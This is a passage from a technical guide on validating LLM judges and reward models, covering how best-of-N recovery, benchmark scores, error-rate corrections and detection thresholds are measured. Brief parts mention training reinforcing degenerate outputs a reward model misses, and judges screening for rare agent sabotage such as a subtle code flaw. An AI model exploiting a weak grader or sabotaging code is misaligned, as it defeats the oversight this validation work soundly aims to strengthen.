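|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same four and a bad one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included a bad answer, but it was no better than before at choosing among the other four answers. A validator who reported only the second row would have recommended the judge for a task it does poorly.

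The study repeated the comparison with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery is within 6 percentage points of the correlation within a prompt. A close match is expected if quality and judge scores both follow a normal distribution within each prompt, with a correlation of ρ. An answer that the judge scores z standard deviations above the prompt's average is then, on average, ρz standard deviations above average in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring answer gains ρ times as much as perfect selection would. A validator who can measure only one thing before using a grader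 for best-of-N selection should measure this correlation or the recovery itself.

Rescaling the scores does not solve the problem. In the study, adjusting each judge's scores to match the reference scores more closely raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average. It hardly changed recovery, because the order of the answers stayed the same.

A judge that does well on pairs may not choose well among four answers. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, its recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 of these were easy pairs with a bad answer. But when judges compared every pair among four answers, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

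Most of this evidence comes from one dataset, and the reference scores are only a proxy for quality. A smaller test on another benchmark's math problems, where answers are either right or wrong, gave a similar recovery of 30%.

### Why selection and training produce mostly close pairs

In best-of-N selection, one model usually writes all the outputs for a prompt, so they tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Suppose their quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two outputs chosen at random differ by 1.13 points on average. The gap between the best two is smaller and shrinks as N grows, averaging 0.73 points with 4 outputs and 0.48 with 16. At a gap of 0.48 points, the sharp grader from the previous section is right only 62% of the time, although it is almost never wrong at a gap of 8.

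Mistakes on close pairs also lose less quality. With 16 outputs, the best one is 1.77 points above the average, and a grader that always chose the second-best would still get 73% of the possible gain. Recovery is the better measure for this use because pair accuracy counts that mistake the same as choosing the worst output, while recovery does not.

A pilot in the best-of-N study used this kind of selection, with four answers from one model to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, the correlation within a prompt was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. The exact figures mean little with so few prompts, but the overall correlation was again a poor guide.

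Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty. As the model being trained improves, its gross failures become rarer, and the reward model has to separate outputs that are more and more alike. The best-of-N study argues by analogy that a weak signal within prompts would make training noisier or slower, but it did not train any models.

Training can also lead a model to produce very strange outputs, such as the meaningless placeholders in the earlier example of a faulty grader. If the reward model cannot recognise these as bad, training will reinforce them. Anyone who trains with a reward model therefore needs both kinds of test.

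### RewardBench 2 and where its predictions fail

Reward models that do best on the original RewardBench get scores about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, a harder test from Malik and colleagues. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are questions from real users that no earlier benchmark had included. Some of the wrong answers contain subtle factual errors, and others answer a slightly different question.

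The drop comes partly from the number of answers per task, as well as from harder answers. Most of the original benchmark's tasks have two answers to choose from, while most of the new one's have four. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to three equally strong wrong answers gives a 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, chance of choosing the right one. The change from two answers to four could therefore account for a drop of 15 points by itself.

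The correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results is good evidence that the benchmark measures something useful. The best-of-N questions came from seven other benchmarks, and scores on the factual section of RewardBench 2 predicted the results best. But the reward models ranged from weak to strong, and a wide range of quality inflates correlations among graders just as it does among outputs. So the benchmark may be much less useful for choosing between two of the top ten models.

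The benchmark score is less closely related to results in training, where a higher score roughly predicted a better result only among the weakest reward models. Malik and colleagues trained a model that started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and the results levelled off near 60.3, the average of a comparable model trained by a different method on the same preference data.

Besides the mismatch in lineage described in the first section, a mismatch between the kinds of prompts the reward model had learned from and those the training run used also made the results much worse. Other reward-model benchmarks also predicted the results of best-of-N selection well but those of training poorly. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

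These mismatches depend on where the outputs came from, not on the size of the quality gap, so harder pairs would not have revealed them. Anyone validating a grader should therefore test it on outputs from the model it will select from or train. Even that may not be enough for training, where a short trial run is the most direct test.

### Correcting a score with error rates from easy cases

Easy cases can also distort a correction that is supposed to make judge-based results more accurate. Developers often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's answers is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adjust this estimate for the judge's mistakes. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it rejects an incorrect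 one. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. To use it, a developer has people label a sample of answers, then estimates q₀ and q₁ from the judge's verdicts on that sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 56% of a model's answers. The developer estimates its error rates on easy cases, where it is right 99% of the time, but it is right only 70% of the time on the answers it has to grade. The table shows the result with each pair of error rates, using the variance formula from Lee and colleagues. The calculation assumes 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers with human labels and a very large test set.

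| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity and specificity | Corrected share of correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 0.99 | 56% | 55% to 58% |
| Answers like those in use | 0.70 | 65% | 48% to 82% |

The easy cases give a wrong answer with a narrow interval, so a reader who saw only the first row would have no reason to doubt it. The representative cases give the right answer, though with a wide interval.

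The error also affects comparisons between models. If a second model's true share is 50%, this judge accepts 50% of its answers, so the two models appear to be 6 points apart instead of 15. Correcting both figures with the error rates from easy cases still leaves them about 6 points apart.

Easy cases can mislead a developer about whether to use a judge at all. If people labelled 200 random answers from the first model and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be about 58% to 72%, much narrower than the judge's 48% to 82%. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. If the model is right half the time and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on human votes from Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 was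 among those that came closest. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Almost any judge would seem accurate enough if its error rates were measured as 1% on easy cases.

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the labelled sample and the test set, though their shares of correct answers can differ. A labelled sample of easy cases violates that assumption. In their main experiment with real data, Lee and colleagues labelled a random 10% of the same Chatbot Arena comparisons, so the sample was as hard as the rest, and the correction reduced the bias for all six models. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, and a developer could do the same for easy and hard cases.

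### When extreme pairs resemble the real task

Some graders only have to catch gross failures. If the summary grader is meant to block summaries that cover the wrong paper or contain no results, extreme-contrast pairs are close to what it will grade in use. It may grade slightly below-average summaries inconsistently, but that does little harm if the developer would accept them anyway.

Extreme cases are also useful when the behaviour being tested for is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a severe failure, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing none. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, by Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, notes that experts advise against recruiting cases and controls separately, except in the first evaluation of a test. The researchers still had to do so in a study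 of hearing tests for children starting school, because the condition was so rare. A developer who wants to know whether a judge can detect sabotage will likewise have to construct examples of it. Bloom's judge may be well suited to this, since it agreed best with people at the two ends of its scale.

However, constructed cases are a poor guide to false alarms. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% screens a million conversations, 100 of which contain the behaviour. It will flag 99 of those and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If its specificity on real conversations is 95% instead of 99%, it will raise about 50,000 false alarms. The developer should therefore measure specificity on real conversations. This takes fairly little human effort when the behaviour is rare, because the judge can screen 10,000 conversations and people need to read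 only the ones it flags. The test should also include harmless conversations that resemble the behaviour, such as a novelist asking how a character might poison someone.

Severe behaviour can be hard to detect. An agent that deletes a database leaves obvious evidence, but one that creates a security flaw by changing a single character in a program may do more damage and leave almost no evidence. A test for severe behaviour should include subtle examples if the judge is supposed to find them.

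### Matching the test to the decision

The right mix of pairs depends on what the developer will do with the grader's verdicts.

| Decision | What the grader will see | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Block gross failures | Ordinary outputs and a few very bad ones | Extreme-contrast pairs, plus ordinary outputs to count false alarms |
| Find rare severe behaviour | Almost only harmless conversations | Constructed cases for sensitivity, real conversations for specificity |
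| Choose the best of N outputs | Several outputs from one model for the same prompt | Recovery on outputs from that model |
| Train a model | Outputs that change as the model improves | Outputs from several stages of training, then a short trial run |
| Rank models on a benchmark | Many prompts, often with models of similar strength | The order of models that are close in quality |

According to the best-of-N study, an overall correlation can still be appropriate for comparing models over many prompts, because mistakes on single answers partly cancel out. But the translation example shows that the models in such a test should be about as close in quality as the ones the developer wants to rank.

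Suppose a developer plans to use the summary grader to choose the best of four summaries. The model that will write the summaries produces four for each of 50 papers, and an expert scores all 200. This takes the expert about 23 hours, using the earlier estimate of 20 minutes to read a paper and 2 minutes to check a summary. The developer can then calculate the grader's recovery directly.

The same scores also show how large the quality gaps are in practice. Suppose that, among the pairs of summaries with different scores, 70% differ by 1 point, 25% by 2 to 4 points and 5% by more. If the grader is right on 62%, 85% and 99% of these pairs respectively, its expected accuracy in use is

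0.70 × 62% + 0.25 × 85% + 0.05 × 99% = 69.6%

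## Measuring the smallest quality gap a grader can detect

The estimate for choosing among four summaries assumed an accuracy for each size of quality gap. A validator can measure these accuracies by running the grader on pairs with known gaps of several sizes. The same results give the grader's detection threshold, which can be defined, for example, as the smallest gap at which its pair accuracy reaches 75%.

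### A quality ladder for the summary grader

The easiest way to get such pairs is to write a series of versions, each with all the faults of the previous one plus one more. For the blood-pressure trial, the validator could write six summaries this way. The scores are invented.

| Version | Fault added at this step | Expert score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 9 |
| 2 | Leaves out the number of patients | 8 |
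| 3 | Leaves out that the drug had no effect in patients over 70 | 6 |
| 4 | Exaggerates the change in blood pressure | 5 |
| 5 | States that the drug worked best in patients over 70 | 3 |
| 6 | States that blood pressure rose instead of falling | 2 |

Because the faults accumulate, the version with fewer faults is better in every pair, even when the gap is small. The expert's scores serve only to measure the size of the gap. Six versions make 15 pairs, including at least two with each gap of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 points. If other papers produce similar scores, 50 papers will supply at least 100 pairs at each of these gaps. At the same reading times as before, the expert needs about 27 hours to score the versions.

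The order of the faults should vary from paper to paper. If omissions always came first and false claims last, most of the small gaps near the top of the ladder would come from omissions. A grader that often misses omissions would then seem to have trouble with small gaps in general. The versions should also have similar lengths, as in any other set of pairs.

Counting ties and contradictory verdicts as wrong made sense for obvious pairs, but on a ladder it is better to give them half a point. A grader that guesses then scores 50%, which is where the curve should start when there is no gap. Suppose that, of 100 pairs with a gap of 1 point, the grader is right in both orders on 45, wrong in both on 21, and undecided or inconsistent on 34. It scores 45 + 17 = 62%. If ties and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, it would score 45%, and a guessing grader would score 25%. A threshold of 75%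 therefore means something different under each rule, so the report has to specify which rule was used.

### Fitting a curve and finding the threshold

The table gives invented results for the summary grader, with 100 pairs at each gap. The last column comes from fitting the logistic curve introduced earlier.

| Quality gap | Pair accuracy | 95% Wilson interval | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
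| 1 | 62% | 52% to 71% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 70% to 86% | 77% |
| 3 | 84% | 76% to 90% | 86% |
| 4 | 92% | 85% to 96% | 92% |
| 6 | 99% | 95% to 99.8% | 98% |

The curve has one unknown, the slope k. Standard statistical software finds the value that makes the observed results most probable, which is 0.62 per point here. The gap at which accuracy reaches a level a is then

g = ln(a / (1 − a)) / k

For an accuracy of 75%, the threshold is ln(3) / 0.62, or 1.8 points. The 95% interval for k is 0.52 to 0.72, so the interval for the threshold is 1.5 to 2.1 points.

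That interval is too narrow because it treats the 500 pairs as independent, although each paper supplied ten of them. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples papers and refits the curve each time, corrects for this. If it gives an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 points, that is the interval to report.

A threshold of 75% is only a convention, and a grader at its threshold still gets one pair in four wrong. If the intended use requires 90% accuracy, the same formula gives a gap of about 3.5 points.

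The logistic curve also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as the gap grows. A grader with a blind spot may level off at, say, 95%. The validator can allow for this by adding a second unknown, λ, for the share of pairs on which the grader only guesses:

P(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−kg))

Without this term, a few mistakes at large gaps would flatten the whole curve and make the threshold look too high. Isotonic regression is an alternative that assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the gap grows. In this example, its fitted accuracy first reaches 75% at a tested gap of 2 points, close to the logistic estimate.

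### Three judges on a ladder of five requirements

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* used a ladder of this kind to test three open models. Dark current is the current a light sensor produces in complete darkness, and the title compares it to a judge's preference when there is nothing to prefer. The ladder covered ten tasks with five requirements each. The answers to each task were similar in length and met from zero to all five requirements. Every better answer met all the requirements that the worse one did. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and ties counted as wrong.

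The study also included pairs with no quality gap. In some, both answers were empty or identical, and in others they met the same requirements in different words. The table shows how often each judge named a winner in those pairs and how often it was right on the ladder.

| Judge | Named a winner, empty or identical answers | Named a winner, same content reworded | Correct, gap of 1 | Correct, gap of 5 | 75% threshold |
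|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 100% | 61% | 100% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 1 or less |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 26% | 94% | 100% | 1 or less |

All three judges were correct every time when the gap was five requirements, so a test with only those pairs would have made them look equally good. The evidence at that gap is limited, because each judge made only 20 calls and the lower confidence limit on its accuracy is 84%. But at a gap of one requirement, Llama did clearly worse than the other two.

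Identical pairs are not a sufficient control. Qwen 2.5 14B never preferred one of two identical answers, but it almost always named a winner when the wording differed. In 45% of the reworded pairs, it chose the same answer in both orders, so it was responding to the wording. In another 53%, it chose the same position in both orders, as Llama did in 97% of these pairs.

At a gap of 1, the 14B model scored perfectly and the 32B model had a 6% error rate. All of the 32B model's errors were ties, so the smaller model may have scored higher only because it hardly ever declared one.

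The ladder is too coarse to compare the thresholds of the two Qwen models, since both were already above 75% at the smallest step. A finer ladder could include half-met requirements. The tasks are also artificial, and nobody checked whether people would agree that meeting one more requirement makes an answer better.

### What a stricter prompt changed

Qwen 2.5 32B also judged some of the pairs with a stricter prompt, which required a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style, length or other surface features. It then stopped picking winners among the reworded answers. But at a gap of one requirement, its accuracy fell from 94% to 50%, with ties making up the rest of its verdicts. At a gap of five, it was still perfect. The prompt change alone therefore moved the 75% threshold from one requirement or less to somewhere between one and five.

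The first version of the study concluded that the prompt had changed only how readily the judge declares a tie, not its resolution (how finely it can tell answers apart). The latest version withdraws that claim because the data neither confirm it nor rule it out.

The noise model from earlier helps explain the difficulty. Suppose the judge names a winner only when its internal scores differ by more than a margin c, and the error in that difference has a standard deviation of s. Then

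share correct at gap g = Φ((g − c) / s)

share of false preferences at gap 0 = 2Φ(−c / s)

The judge's resolution is g/s, the size of the gap relative to the error. Combining the two equations gives

g/s = z(share correct) + z(1 − half the share of false preferences)

where z is the inverse of Φ. With the original prompt, this is z(0.94) + z(0.87), or about 2.7. With the strict prompt, the first term is z(0.5), which is 0, and the second is infinite because there were no false preferences. But zero in 120 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would make the resolution 2.2. The strict prompt could thus have made the judge's resolution somewhat worse, left it alone or improved it.

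The latest version tests the two abilities separately on 102 new items. The duplicate test checks that the judge has no preference between identical answers, and the utility test checks that it picks the better of two answers often enough to be useful. All four main combinations of judge and prompt passed the duplicate test, but the two with the strict prompt failed the utility test. A validator who ran only the duplicate test would have approved all four. Later runs with other set-ups did not repeat these failures, so a strict prompt does not always have this effect. In those runs, GPT-OSS with the neutral prompt did not meet the study's limit for preferences between duplicates.

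A small experiment in the same study suggests that a judge's threshold can also depend on what else is in the prompt. On 32 programming tasks, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts on two programs with and without a third program that was not allowed to win. With the neutral prompt, adding the third program reduced Qwen 3.8's correct ties on equivalent programs from 100% to 86%, but raised its accuracy on unequal ones from 92% to 98%. GPT-OSS made no errors either way.

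### Close pairs with no measured gap

Many benchmarks of difficult pairs record which output is better but not by how much. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that is relevant to the summary grader, ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on a supplied text. The judge must apply four criteria in a fixed order: whether an answer rightly refuses a question that can't be answered from the text, whether the output is faithful to the text, whether it is complete, and whether it is concise. Each criterion matters only if the outputs are equal on the earlier ones.

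The benchmark uses the strict both-orders rule, so guessing scores 25%. The best of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%, but its results varied greatly by criterion.

| Deciding criterion | o1, answers to questions | o1, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

The low conciseness scores probably have a cause other than a high detection threshold. Among the answers to questions, the wordier ones averaged 281 tokens (word pieces) and the better ones 116, so the difference in length was not tiny. A score of 15.3% is below chance, which suggests that o1 detected the extra length and favored it. Adding more padding to widen the gap could make such a judge even less accurate.

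A judge can also reach the correct verdict using the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether they had used the right one. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when correct verdicts counted only if they were based on the right criterion. Telling the judges which criterion to use improved their results only slightly. Neither a vote among three judges nor a vote among ten repeated calls helped much.

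The 55.3% is a poor guide to current judges because o1 is old. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) used the same both-orders rule on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can tell objectively right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 84.9% and the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 59.7%. JudgeBench does not test for conciseness, so these results cannot show whether newer models still prefer long answers.

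A validator could turn such a benchmark into a threshold test by having experts score both outputs in each pair on a common scale. The validator should then fit a separate curve for each criterion, because a single curve would mix faithfulness, where o1 did fairly well, with conciseness, where it was often worse than guessing.

### The quality range behind a judge's scores

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a judge's ordinary scores instead of pairs. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. In this study, the quality of an output, θ, takes the place of ability. The chance that a judge gives the output a score of at least k is

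P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α measures how sharply scores change with quality. The researchers fitted this model separately to human scores and to each judge's scores from four slightly different wordings of the prompt. This gives a separate estimate of every output's quality for each judge.

They then compared the range of quality covered by each scale:

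range = median θ of outputs with the top score − median θ of outputs with the bottom score

ratio = judge's range / people's range

A ratio near 1 means the judge's scale covers about as much quality as the human one. Choi and colleagues call a judge with a ratio above 1 insensitive, because an output has to improve more to move from the bottom score to the top than on the human scale. Seven judges scored summaries from SummEval on four criteria, and 26 of the 28 ratios were above 1. For consistency with the source text, the criterion closest to faithfulness, the ratios ranged from 1.29 to 2.20.

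However, the ratio is not a detection threshold. It depends partly on how often each judge and the people use the extreme scores, because the model assumes that θ has a standard deviation of about 1 for all of them. Suppose a judge and a group of people rank all the outputs identically. The people give the top score to the best 20% and the bottom score to the worst 20%, so the median θ is 1.28 for the top-scored outputs and −1.28 for the bottom-scored ones. The judge gives those scores to only the best and worst 5%, so its medians are 1.96 and −1.96. The ratio is then 3.92/2.56, or about 1.5, even though the judge orders every pair correctly.

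The study's plots of θ against human scores are more useful to a validator. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimate of quality rose with the human score. For the visual quality of edited images, some judges' estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose, which suggests that those judges were not assessing what people meant by quality. The method needs only existing scores, so a validator can find such problems with little extra work before building a ladder. It does not yet cover judges that compare pairs.

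### When people cannot agree on the better output

The faults in a ladder determine which version is better, but real outputs rarely have such a clear order. One summary may include a minor finding that the other omits, while the other is easier to read. If experts are evenly split, there may be no single right verdict. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), who studied how to validate judges in such cases, call this rating indeterminacy. When a pair has no single right verdict, a grader cannot be wrong about it, so the validator cannot use that pair to measure the grader's accuracy.

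In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify pairs of equally good answers automatically, so that they could test whether judges favour their own writing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

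To check this rule, the researchers had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of indistinguishable quality. They chose answers with similar scores to make the task hard, and they used sorting because forcing people to pick a winner between nearly equal answers adds noise. The rule matched the experts' majority grouping for 79.8% of pairs, and the experts agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.64.

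That is a decent result for borderline cases, but the rule still misclassified about one pair in five by the experts' standard. This may be mainly because the 0.25-point limit is smaller than the error in the scores. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so some pairs labelled equal probably differ in quality.

Before interpreting a judge's preference for its own answers, Yang and colleagues required the judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of 100 obvious pairs, which had a quality gap of 2.5 points or more. Without this check, a judge that chose at random would have looked unbiased.

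When a validator's experts disagree, the right remedy depends on why they disagree. If one output is better and the experts sometimes miss it, more raters will help. The table assumes that each rater is right 73% of the time and makes independent mistakes, as in the earlier example of a 1-point gap. The last column shows what the sharp grader, whose true accuracy is also 73%, would score against the majority label.

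| Raters per pair | Majority label is right | Sharp grader's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 88% | 67% |
| 9 | 93% | 70% |

If the experts disagree because one values completeness and another values clarity, adding raters will only measure their disagreement more precisely. A rubric that ranks the two criteria, as ContextualJudgeBench does, could resolve some of these cases.

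More pairs make the interval narrower but do not remove the error caused by wrong labels. With one rater per pair, the sharp grader would still score 61% even on a million pairs. But more pairs can be the best use of the experts' time if the aim is only to find out which of two graders is better. With 900 ratings available, the expected gap between the sharp and blunt graders would be 2.2 standard errors with one rater on each of 900 pairs, but only 1.4 with nine raters on each of 100 pairs.

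Objective answers avoid the problem where they exist. They can come from a series of texts with increasing numbers of factual errors, from mathematics problems, or from programs with tests. However, how small a gap a grader can detect in factual accuracy is weak evidence of how well it detects gaps in clarity or tone.

Another option is to let both the experts and the grader call ties. This suits pairs whose difference is too small to matter, but a tie can also mean that the grader missed a difference, as in Qwen 2.5 32B's results with the strict prompt.

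Some pairs will remain disputed, and these are best left unlabeled. The earlier rules for deleting pairs apply here too. If experts cannot agree on most natural pairs with a gap below 1 point, the report should not give a threshold below 1 point for natural outputs.

For the summary grader, it is sensible to use the ladder for the main curve and add about 100 pairs of ordinary summaries, each labelled by three experts. If accuracy at the same quality gap is much lower on the ordinary pairs, and label errors do not explain the difference, the faults in the ladder's summaries are probably easier to detect than those in the summaries the grader will score in practice.

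### A short reporting template

To judge the result, a reader needs the model version, prompt and scoring scale, plus five other things. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

| Item | What to report | Summary grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gap definition | The scale, who scored the outputs and how the pairs were made | Points on an expert's 10-point scale; accumulated faults in summaries of 50 papers |
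| Accuracy by gap | Pair accuracy, number of pairs, share of ties and the rule for counting them | 62%, 79%, 84%, 92% and 99% at gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6; 100 pairs each; half a point for ties and contradictions; 34% of these at a gap of 1 |
| Controls | Results on identical and reworded pairs, and the score of a length-only rule | Ties on 20 of 20 identical pairs and 17 of 20 reworded ones; length-only rule scores 52% |
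| Threshold | The gap, the accuracy level and the interval | 1.8 points for 75% accuracy; 95% interval 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Intended use | The decisions the evidence supports, and those it does not | Suitable for comparing summaries at least 4 points apart; unsuitable for choosing between drafts 1 point apart |

The last row matters for the developer who wanted the best of four summaries, because most pairs in that example were only 1 point apart, below the threshold. The developer could still use the grader if about 70% accuracy is good enough, but should not expect the 99% it achieved on the widest gaps.
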